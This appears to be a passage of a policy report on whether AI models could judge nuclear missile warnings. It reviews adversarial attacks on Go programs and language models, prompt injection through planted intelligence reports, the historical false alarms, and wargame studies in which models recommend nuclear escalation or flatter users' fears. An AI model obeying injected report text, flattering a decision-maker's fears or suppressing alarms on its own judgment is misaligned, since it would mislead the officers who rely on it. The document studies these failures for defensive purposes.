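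An attacker could also deliberately cause false alarms to wear down the crews' trust in the system before a real strike. In the earlier crisis example, raising the false-alarm rate from one per 1,000 days to one per 100 days would cut the chance that an alarm is real from 91% to 50%.

Dual phenomenology protects better against a faked attack than a hidden one. Suppose, for illustration, that an opponent has a 30% chance of fooling the satellites and an independent 30% chance of fooling the radars. The opponent has a 9% chance of fooling both, which is necessary to fake a confirmed attack. The chance of fooling at least one, which is enough to prevent confirmation of a real attack, is 51%. Officers can act on a single sensor in a crisis, but that makes an attack easier to fake.

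### Why small changes can fool a model

A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, such as "missile" and "not a missile". Its training examples fix the borders near them but leave large areas where the borders could run almost anywhere. An adversarial input crosses a border because of a change that a person would think irrelevant or might not notice. Such inputs are so rare in ordinary data that a normal test will almost never include one.

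Image classifiers beat people on a standard test about a decade ago, but changes too small to see still fool them (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025). *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* quotes the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's summary of research on such attacks: "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere."

The best established remedy is adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its average error:

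minimise the average of error(x)

Adversarial training reduces the average of the worst errors an opponent could cause:

minimise the average of [the largest error(t(x)) for any t in T]

Here x is a training example and T is the set of changes that an opponent might make to it. The method's main weakness is that the developer has to specify T in advance. For a warning system, T would include decoys, jamming and flight paths that the enemy has kept secret.

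### Superhuman programs that lose to weak opponents

The board game Go provides a clean test of whether great skill brings robustness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training an opponent through many games against a frozen copy of it. The training used about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo much stronger than the best human players, even though the opponent itself lost to amateurs. It won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

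Searching more positions before each move helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of its games when it searched ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. KataGo's developers added some ring positions to its training, after which the original opponent almost never won. Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further, and it won 47% of its games against the improved program.

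Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. None stopped newly trained opponents:

- KataGo had continued to train on ring positions, but a new opponent won 91% of games with a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away stones.
- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. A new opponent won 81% of games after using less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defended program.
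- They built a program on a different type of neural network, and it lost 78% of games.

The defences did make attacks harder. The opponent that won 81% of games won only 4% when the defended program searched eight times as many positions. Tseng and colleagues also found it easy to defend against any one fixed attack, and they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure.

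The Go results show that outperforming every human does not make a system hard to fool. They are weaker evidence of how easily an enemy could fool a frontier model. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from learning by self-play, which is not the main way developers train general-purpose models, and the attackers could query a copy of KataGo as often as they liked. The amateurs' wins are more encouraging for warning because they suggest that people and machines may have different blind spots. The crew would need to see the underlying data to benefit from this, since KataGo's confidence gave no sign of trouble.

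### Larger models and longer reasoning

Some of the same researchers later studied whether larger language models are harder to fool. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. When models without special defensive training had to judge whether film reviews were positive, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. In a spam-detection test, however, a roughly fiftyfold increase in size made the attack more successful, and when models had to compare the lengths of words, size made no difference.

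Howe and colleagues also compared the computing power that attackers and defenders needed. When the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by using less than twice as much as before. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and if the trend continued, defence would eventually take less computing power than attack. This crossover is a projection, because their largest models were small by the standards of 2026.

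Zaremba and colleagues found more consistent gains from giving a model longer to reason. They tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini without training them against the attacks, and in many tasks the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as reasoning time increased. Forty human testers needed an average of 11 attempts to make o1-preview break its rules at the lowest reasoning setting, and 22.6 at the highest. But the gains were clear only when the task had an unambiguous right answer, and attackers kept finding loopholes where the rules were open to interpretation. Judging whether a nuclear attack is under way is ambiguous in much the same way, and a warning system may have only seconds to reason.

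Two other papers limit the result further. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when the attacked input resembles the training data, and that it helps already robust models more than weak ones. Few public models were trained on data resembling missile tracks. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that extra reasoning made models less robust if the attacker could see the intermediate steps. A warning centre that shows officers a model's reasoning, as the Pentagon's recent call for bids requires, would have to guard that reasoning as closely as the sensor data.

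The pessimistic evidence comes from attacks on defences that had looked successful. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences had held the success rate of a fixed set of known attacks to as little as 1%, but an adapted attack beat both more than 95% of the time. The researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among other places, so they had little reason to exaggerate the weakness of language models.

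These findings are compatible, because longer reasoning can make an attack harder without making it impossible for a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets to test whether a defence could be broken at all. A warning centre needs to know that too, since its likely opponents include states with very large budgets.

### Reports that act as instructions

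A general-purpose model receives both its instructions and the reports it analyses as text, so it must distinguish between them. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a report so that the model treats it as an instruction. A classifier of infrared signatures is not open to this attack because it does not take instructions.

Intelligence services have always dealt with planted lies, and Singer notes in AI Frontiers that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images online and spread them. Unlike a lie, which has to convince a person, an injected instruction only has to affect the model, and the officer may never see it. It might cause the model to omit certain reports from its summary or to describe a launch as a test.

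*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people to make 22 models break their rules. Attempts to extract confidential information succeeded 29.8% of the time when the instruction arrived in outside material, compared with 7.8% when the attacker addressed the model directly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition with 13 models in which success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. The paper found that robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its capability.

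Developers have since reported large improvements. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack across 129 browser scenarios. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. These results are the best evidence that developers can fix the problem. But even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the absence of failures would be consistent with a true failure rate as high as 2.3%, and an opponent would not choose attacks at random. The Decoder adds that OpenAI had acknowledged that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

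Results for other models vary widely with the setting. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of those hidden in outside content. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. A warning centre could not use tests on web pages to infer how well a model would resist planted diplomatic cables.

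More capable models are not reliably better at resisting attacks. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. Weaker models may sometimes resist because they are less able to carry out the planted instruction. Safeguards around a model can matter more than the choice of model. In browser tests by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 on its own failed 8.0% of the time, while the older Sonnet 4 with improved safeguards failed 2.0% of the time.

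### What limits an opponent

Researchers who run these tests can usually see what happened and try again. An enemy of a nuclear warning system cannot easily do either, because the sensors, the software and their responses are classified. The adversarial program built by Wang and colleagues won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other superhuman Go programs that it had not trained against. But secrecy doesn't remove the underlying weakness. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the ring trick from game records and won more than 90% of games against a program that the team did not run. If the warning centre had adapted a public model, an enemy could also practise on that model, since some attacks transfer between models.

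Repeated attempts greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. In another Gray Swan test, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one strong attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed at least once 99% of the time, so the model evidently resisted some attacks consistently. A state is unlikely to start a nuclear war on a 4.7% chance of hiding its attack, but a third party who wants a false alarm can accept many failures if each attempt takes little effort and nobody traces it.

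Deceiving the sensors themselves is expensive. To fake a launch, an opponent needs something that burns as hot and as long as a rocket to fool infrared satellites, and it must follow a believable path to fool radars. Almost any opponent able to do this would have its own missiles. Decoys released after the motor burns out can confuse the count of warheads, but they do not hide the launch. A large disarming strike is also hard to hide because the system would have to miss nearly every missile, though a strike with only a few submarine-launched missiles would give it fewer chances to detect the attack.

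Putting false data into the computers would not take this physical effort, as the 1979 training tape incident showed, but an outsider would first have to get into a protected network. Planting text may be easier still, because intelligence analysts deliberately collect outside material. If planted reports led a model to overestimate the chance of an attack, officers could believe a false alarm that had an ordinary cause. Reports that made it underestimate the chance could lead officers to doubt a real alarm.

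The remedy for double counting is to keep the political estimate separate from the sensor evidence. This would also limit the damage here, provided that different software produced each. A planted report might then distort the estimate, but it could not add or remove a track on the radar screen.

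## Whether a model could have judged the historical false alarms correctly

The four best-known false alarms were accidents, caused by a software test, a faulty chip, sunlight on clouds and a scientific rocket. Each time, people realised within minutes that no attack was under way. Critics doubt that a machine would have judged the alarms correctly, while an optimist can reply that most of the evidence was in the data. Settling the question requires looking at what the officers knew and how they learned it.

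### Four alarms

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD's headquarters showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom 1979) forwarded an account by Harold Brown, the defense secretary, to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Brown wrote that the infrared satellites and the radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed the mismatch within a minute, because some sensor data reached them directly as well as through NORAD's computers. A threat assessment conference rejected the warning in under six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was underway.

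Events looked worse from the White House. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, later director of the CIA. Brzezinski's military assistant, Odom, phoned him to report 250 missiles, then again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute from calling the president when Odom phoned a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The archive also reports that the alarm came from software simulating an attack, not from a wrong training tape, as is usually said. NORAD was using the software to test its computers, and it somehow passed into the live display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force chief of staff that investigators could not reproduce the failure.

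In June 1980 a chip at NORAD began inserting the digit 2 into messages that should have contained only zeros. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, describes the results. On 3 June Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles, then 200, and a few minutes later 2,020. The Pentagon's screen showed nothing for the first twelve minutes, then 200 missiles, then 220 that had supposedly already landed. NORAD's own screens, which received the data by another route, stayed clear. Brown wrote that the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning because the sensors showed no missiles, but the threat assessment conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first false display.

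The most famous false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a new Soviet satellite warning system called Oko reported a missile launch from the United States. According to armscontrol.ru, sunlight reflecting off clouds caused the alarm, and the reports increased to five as more clouds lit up. Horowitz and colleagues note that the system gave the alarm its highest level of confidence. It had also alerted the general staff automatically, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000), and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors what he made of it. He decided in less than five minutes that the reports were false.

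On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar at Olenegorsk detected what looked like a four-stage missile off the coast of Norway. Its altitude and range resembled those of an American Trident II submarine missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). It was a research rocket carrying instruments to study the northern lights. NTI's *When Yeltsin Reached for the Nuclear Briefcase* adds that the Norwegians had notified Russia in advance, but the message never went up the chain of command. The alert reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Officials in Moscow quickly realised the mistake, according to Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020). Yeltsin said the next day that he and his commanders had followed the rocket throughout its flight. The EUCOM history describes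 a high northbound path that peaked at 1,453 km, so the rocket would have looked less like an attack on Russia the longer they watched.

| Alarm | What the system reported | Main evidence against it | Who held that evidence | Time to reject it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | A mass attack, with over 200 submarine missiles | Satellites and radars detected nothing | Officers with direct sensor feeds | 6 to 8 minutes |
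| June 1980 | Counts that jumped between 2 and 2,020 | No sensor detections, and screens that disagreed | Duty officers at several command posts | Minutes, though the conference ended after 32 |
| September 1983 | Five missiles, at the highest confidence | Small attack, new system, no sightings by other operators | Petrov and his colleagues | Under 5 minutes |
| January 1995 | One missile resembling a Trident II | The path, and an advance notice | Radar crews, and whoever had received the notice | A few minutes |

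### Silent sensors and odd attacks

The lack of confirmation mattered most in the two American cases, and a current model could easily have used it. Lin argued that an AI integrating the data in 1979 would almost certainly have reported an attack. Brown's account weakens that argument, because the test data entered NORAD's computers, not the satellites or radars. A model that read only NORAD's processed output would have been fooled, as Lin says, but one that also received the direct feeds would have found 200 missiles in the processed output and none in the feeds.

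The model's place in the network would therefore have mattered more than its capability. In 1980, as Hart and Goldwater explain, only the satellites and one type of radar sent data directly to all four main command posts. The other sensors reported only through NORAD. NORAD could not see what its computers were sending to everyone else, so officers had to compare screens by telephone. A model with access to all the screens would have found the disagreement in seconds, but so would a simple program. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists the remedies that NORAD chose, none of which needed AI: software that traced each outgoing message, a display of what the other command posts were receiving, and a separate building for tests.

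The ground radars' silence in 1983 was weaker evidence of a false alarm than many retellings imply. Petrov said in an interview carried by the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) that he considered the radars' failure to confirm a launch. But those radars could detect a missile only well after launch, and he decided within minutes, so their silence deserved almost no weight. The same is true of radar silence when a glide vehicle is still below the horizon.

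The size of the reported attack was better evidence. Petrov thought the United States would start a nuclear war only with a massive strike, not with five missiles. Suppose he had considered a real attack and a false alarm equally likely before he knew the number, and that so few launches would appear in one in 50 real first strikes and four in five false alarms. The number would then cut the chance of a real attack to about 2%. A general-purpose model could make this argument, which requires only common knowledge about nuclear strategy.

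But the same argument would have been useless in 1979, when the false attack was about as large as a real one should have been. It can also mislead, because a few missiles aimed at leaders or radars might be the opening of a larger strike. In June 1980, duty officers could see that the displays were implausible because 220 missiles had supposedly landed and nobody had reported an explosion. A week earlier, on 28 May, false data had shown 9,000 missiles for a few seconds, far more than the Soviet Union had. Software could catch such contradictions if it checked the display against independent evidence instead of accepting the display as its input.

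### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Petrov's distrust of Oko would have been harder for a model to copy. The PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) quotes Vasily Lata, a retired Russian general, as saying that the satellites were still in trial operation and that the officers on duty had no experience with the new complex. Chatham House describes Petrov's choice as intuition, guided by experience that Soviet warning systems were patchy. Petrov told the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* that the strength and clarity of the alert also made him suspicious. A target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he doubted that one could pass them all in those conditions.

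Some of this knowledge could have been written down. If the trial had produced one false alarm a month and the chance of an attack that day was 1 in 1,000, Bayes' rule gives a 3% chance that the alarm was real. A model with the fault records could do that calculation, but the records may have been incomplete. In some interviews Petrov gave late entries in the duty log as a reason for his discharge. If that is true, the official record of that night was itself written late. Officers probably never logged what they said to one another about a system they didn't trust.

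Unlike shop talk, the political climate produces a lot of text, and in 1983 that text wrongly made an attack seem more likely. The National Security Archive (2018) published a speech in which the KGB chairman, Yuri Andropov, described the agency's main objective from 1981 as not missing enemy preparations for a nuclear strike. Other documents in the collection show that senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike under cover of NATO exercises in 1983. A model that read those files might have put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, and the alarm would then have had a 23% chance of being real. Petrov recalled that he had no time to think about starting a world war and had to decide how reliable the computer's information was, and he may have judged better because he ignored the politics.

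Even in hindsight, it is hard to judge how tense US-Soviet relations were at the time of the November 1979 false alarm. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that tensions were low and that this made officers sceptical from the start. The National Security Archive's account of the same alarm says tensions had worsened over the previous year. It also cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argued that the same false alarms could have ended worse in a tense period or if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests.

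The 1995 false alarm happened partly because a notice of the rocket launch did not reach the radar crew at Olenegorsk. A model with access to the right ministry's correspondence could have matched the rocket to the notice in seconds, which is the strongest historical support for the optimists' claim about combining sources. A model with only the radar data would have been in the same position as the crew, able to follow the track and wait.

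### Replaying the cases without measuring memory

An optimist can reasonably argue that present models should be able to reach the same verdicts, because they can combine the relevant evidence faster than an officer on the telephone. In the American cases the decisive evidence was in the sensor feeds, and in 1995 it was in the track and a letter. In 1983 much of it was general knowledge about how nuclear wars might start, along with a fault record. Researchers can test whether models given this evidence do reach the same verdicts.

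Giving a model the information available at the time and asking whether the attack is real would prove very little, because all four stories are famous and appear many times in the text on which developers train models. A model told that a new satellite system has reported five launches in 1983 can answer correctly by remembering Petrov. Researchers call this contamination, meaning that the answers to the test were in the training data. Changing the names and dates might not be enough, since the combination of five missiles, a new system and radars that detected nothing is recognisable. Models probably also learned the maxim that nobody starts a war with five missiles from Petrov's story.

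All four famous alarms were false, so a program that always answered "false alarm" would get them all right. A useful test also has to include cases in which an attack is under way, and somebody must invent those cases.

One design would test a model on invented cases in closely matched pairs. Suppose a country's new satellites report six launches. In one version, a radar with a clear view of the flight path sees nothing. In the other, the only difference is that the radar is under repair. The missing track is strong evidence of a false alarm in the first case and no evidence in the second. A model that recognised the Petrov pattern would give the same answer to both, while a model that reasoned from the evidence would not. Because the testers generate the cases, they also know how often each combination of signals comes from an attack, so they can compare the model's stated probability with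 the correct one.

Testers could measure the effect of memory by giving the model disguised historical cases along with invented ones of equal difficulty. If it did much better on the disguised cases, the difference would probably be due to recall. They could also ask the model which event each case reminded it of and analyse the cases it recognised separately. The evidence should arrive in the order officers received it, with time stamps, because a summary written afterwards tends to include only the facts that turned out to matter. *3/6 June False Indications*, a Pentagon talking paper, states that on 3 June 1980 the Atlantic Command wrongly reported that it too had indications of submarine missiles, and a fair replay would include that mistake.

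Governments have better test material in alarms they never made public, because these could not have leaked into a model's training data. The incident of 28 May 1980, for example, was unknown outside the government until the National Security Archive published Brown's memo in 2012. However, the unpublished cases would also all be false alarms.

No published experiment seems to have replayed the four alarms with frontier models, whether or not the alarms were disguised, although a military may have done so in secret. The nearest public tests use simulated crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), for example, evaluates models' tendencies in scenarios about escalation, proliferation and arms control, not their ability to judge whether a warning is real. The optimists' argument about the historical alarms is therefore plausible but untested.

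### How good the officers were

The human record is weaker evidence than it looks. It is subject to survivorship bias, because if officers had failed to recognise one of these alarms as false and a nuclear war had followed, there might be few people left to write about it. Even without that bias, four successes in four attempts would be statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 53% per alarm. The bias weakens the evidence further but doesn't make it worthless, since a mistaken launch would probably have left some survivors and records.

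People also made mistakes during the alarms that ended well. Brzezinski had nearly decided to advise retaliation when the third call came. The Atlantic Command reported missiles that were not there. After the first June alarm, NORAD installed software to catch a repeat, but it did not work at first, and three days later Strategic Air Command again had its bomber crews start their engines. Direct data from sensors that detected no missiles corrected most of these errors, which is evidence for the value of good procedure at least as much as good intuition.

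Petrov did not claim to have been sure. In the interview carried by the Los Angeles Times, he put the odds at 50-50, yet he reported a malfunction to his superiors. The PIR Center article, which is openly hostile to his reputation, points out that he said in some interviews that he was forbidden to use the reports of the operators watching the satellite images, and in others that their failure to see a launch helped him decide. These accounts could both be true if he broke the rule, but they make it hard to tell what evidence he acted on. A test that scored a model against his stated reasons would therefore rely on decades-old memories that vary between interviews.

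A well-calibrated model with Petrov's information and doubts would have estimated a 50% chance of attack. Reporting that estimate would have been more honest than calling the alarm false, but possibly more dangerous, depending on how the general staff treated such a number. Specialists disagree about whether Soviet leaders would have launched on a warning alone. Higher command posts would still have checked the alarm against other sensors, so Petrov's report was probably one safeguard among several.

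### Whether a model should break protocol

Accounts of the Soviet protocol differ. Petrov told the BBC that it required him to base his decision on the computer's readouts. A model trained to follow that rule would have reported an attack, because the computer gave the alarm its highest confidence rating. According to the PIR Center article, Petrov only had to pass the alarm to the main warning centre, which would check it, and was not responsible for analysing the situation. A model that followed this version would have passed on the alarm without comment, and officers with access to other sensors would have had to find the mistake without Petrov's warning.

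American officers departed from procedure too. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the West Coast indicated with high confidence that a submarine missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have opened a conference that included Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officers considered doing so but held back. That looks sensible, because the object was an old rocket body falling out of orbit and few attackers would aim at open ocean. But if the missile had been real and the predicted landing point wrong, the president would have lost some of the few minutes available.

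Hart and Goldwater saw the same tension in June 1980. They thought checklists would be essential under the pressure of a real attack but doubted that anyone could write one for every situation. The later instruction to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' turned part of the officers' judgment into a rule, and a model following it would have handled the June 1980 false alarms correctly without special insight. Contextual judgment matters most when something goes wrong in a new way, before anyone has written a rule for it.

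A model could be required to pass on every alarm that met the threshold but allowed to attach its reasons for doubt, such as a clear radar screen or a launch notice. If it could suppress alarms and wrongly dismissed one real attack in a hundred, officers would never see the alarm for that attack. But a model that added a doubt to every alarm would encourage officers to ignore the alarm, the doubt or both. Brown told Carter that he was determined to prevent a related problem, in which repeated false alarms cause a real one to be ignored.

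## Framing and flattery in crisis intelligence analysis

Officers who already expect an attack put that expectation into the questions they ask. Suppose a country disperses its bombers during a crisis. One officer asks a general-purpose model what evidence suggests that the country is about to strike, while another asks whether the dispersal could be an exercise. The model has the same intelligence reports both times, but its answers may support opposite conclusions.

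Framing sensitivity means that the same facts, worded differently, produce different answers. Even a hint of what the user believes may trigger sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A narrow classifier of infrared signatures has neither problem because nobody asks it questions in words.

Framing and flattery are most dangerous when leaders already suspect an attack. Suppose a president thinks an attack is as likely as not and asks a model whether the intelligence points to one. An unbiased model might answer yes in 90% of real attacks and 30% of false alarms, so by Bayes' rule a yes would raise the chance of an attack to 75%. Now suppose the model is biased towards confirming the president's fear and answers yes in 95% of real attacks and 80% of false alarms. A yes should then raise the chance only to 54%, but a president who didn't know about the bias would still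 put it at 75%. A bias towards agreement would also reassure a president who doubted a real warning.

### When the same question gets different answers

The most detailed public evidence on nuclear questions comes from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, which Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI released in August 2026. Two specialists in international security wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 are about how far a state should escalate a crisis. The rest cover arms control, building nuclear weapons and stopping other states from building them. The researchers varied which country makes the decision and added framing sentences, producing 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

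In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the prompts, from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, a model recommended threatening or using nuclear force in at least one run and a lesser option in at least one other. The models were least consistent in these crisis scenarios, compared with 65% agreement on arms control and 99% on whether to build nuclear weapons.

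The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of responses. Nearly all of these were threats, since every model chose use less than 2% of the time. Part of the difference between models arose because they did not always answer the same prompt the same way. About 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers were to prompts on which it also gave non-nuclear answers.

This makes it easy for an official to get a preferred answer by asking again. If a model recommends a nuclear option one time in five, someone who asks five times has a 67% chance of seeing it at least once. A warning centre could prevent this by running every question many times and showing officers the whole spread of answers.

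Repetition does not help if the wording shifts all the answers in the same direction. Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of wording by adding two sentences to the escalation scenarios, one stating that the situation endangered the country's survival and the other raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The rate of nuclear options rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change, which is mildly encouraging. The test may slightly overstate how sensitive the first three models are to wording, because a threat to a country's survival is arguably a new fact and not just a new wording.

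Changing the country had a larger effect. Averaged across models, the rate of choosing nuclear options was 31% when the model was advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often for North Korea, while Claude did so most often for France and Pakistan. Some of this variation may be sound analysis, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some threaten early use. But a model that carried the same association between North Korea and nuclear use into warning would treat a North Korean launch as more suspicious from the start, and officers who then added their own suspicion would be counting the same concern twice.

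Jensen and colleagues are careful not to overstate their results. The scenarios have no correct answers, and the researchers did not collect answers from human experts, so nobody knows whether officers would agree with themselves more than 43% of the time. The multiple-choice format also leaves out sensible responses such as consulting allies or asking for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, models chose it 19% of the time, but most of the alternatives they proposed resembled a listed option. The scenarios also ask only what a country should do, so a model that gives unstable advice about retaliation could still judge a radar track consistently.

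### Rewording and translation

Engineers can make a model more consistent by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. At a temperature of zero, a model usually gives the same answer to the same prompt. But officers in a crisis would phrase the same question in different ways, and the model may still give them different answers.

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) tested this on models that are now old in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. They asked the models for advice in a simulated US-China crisis over Taiwan, let them answer in their own words, and scored how much pairs of answers differed in meaning. Replacing words with synonyms gave a score of about 0.08 and changing the meaning of a text gave about 0.37, so they took 0.25 or more as a sign of some real difference.

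Even at a temperature of zero, the answers to 20 rewordings of the same prompt differed in substance, not just in phrasing. Asking the identical question repeatedly at the default temperature of 1 produced significantly more variation, and rewording had roughly the same effect as a temperature of 0.2. The paper's abstract makes the effect of rewording seem larger, probably because it also counts prompts that changed the countries or the model's role. A warning centre could remove most of the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, but the variation from wording would remain.

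Language can matter much more than wording. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move in a game between two fictional countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. Launching guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation, and the prompt didn't mention civilians or morality. Touchent ran each version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched at these rates in English and Japanese:

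| Position of the nuclear-armed side | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% |
| Level | 93% | 17% |
| Winning easily | 40% | 0% |

Gemini Pro 3.1 showed a similar drop when its side was winning easily, from 53% to 13%. Five other models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

A further experiment suggests that the language a model reasons in matters more than the language of the question. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write out its analysis in English, the launch rate in the easily won game rose from 40% to 93%. When the prompt stayed in English but Touchent told the model to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. An instruction to write out the reasoning looks harmless, and a warning centre might well include one so that officers could follow the analysis. American and Japanese officers using the same model in their own languages might also receive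 different advice on the same crisis.

Launching was always the winning move in this game, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a model would recommend a strike in a real crisis. The differences between versions are more informative, because the strategic situation was the same in each.

### Deadlines and goals

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the King's College London study that Peters cited for his 95% figure. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced its intended move and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously. The software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the move knew it was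 an accident.

King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for a battlefield, in 95% of the games. Claude used them in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out strategic war was much rarer. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule pushed an already extreme choice to the maximum, and Gemini chose it once deliberately. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

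The effect of deadlines is the result most relevant to warning. Nine games had no deadline and twelve had one. Payne scored actions on a scale where 450 is the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. The median of GPT-5.2's highest score in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Claude's was around 850 in both. Testing GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have made it look cautious.

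Every missile warning comes with a deadline, but Payne's deadlines differ because they marked the point at which a losing side would lose for good and did not reduce the time a model had to reason. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the other details. The sample is also small, since GPT-5.2 played only four open-ended games and eight with deadlines against the other models.

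The models' forecasts resemble attack assessment more than their moves do, and the forecasts were often good, with Claude's off by 85 points on average and GPT-5.2's by 97. But the failures came at the worst moments. In one game, GPT-5.2 had made threats for many turns without carrying them out. On the last turn before the deadline, Gemini cited this pattern and predicted an all-out conventional mobilisation. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which the accident rule then turned into all-out war. Gemini had framed its opponent as a bluffer and fitted the new evidence to that frame, much as a human analyst might, and in a warning centre the result would be a missed attack.

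Critics have mostly questioned what the simulations measure. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models are evidence about the models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They think the models escalate partly because of the text they were trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are largely about threats and resolve, and to deter others, governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. If this is right, a model that analyzes an adversary's statements during a crisis may take them too literally, because its training text contained far less of the private doubt behind them.

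In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suggest that the game itself may cause the escalation. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ran a few crisis games between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. Their games also let models describe their moves freely, whereas Payne's offered a menu, and they say they do not know which difference mattered.

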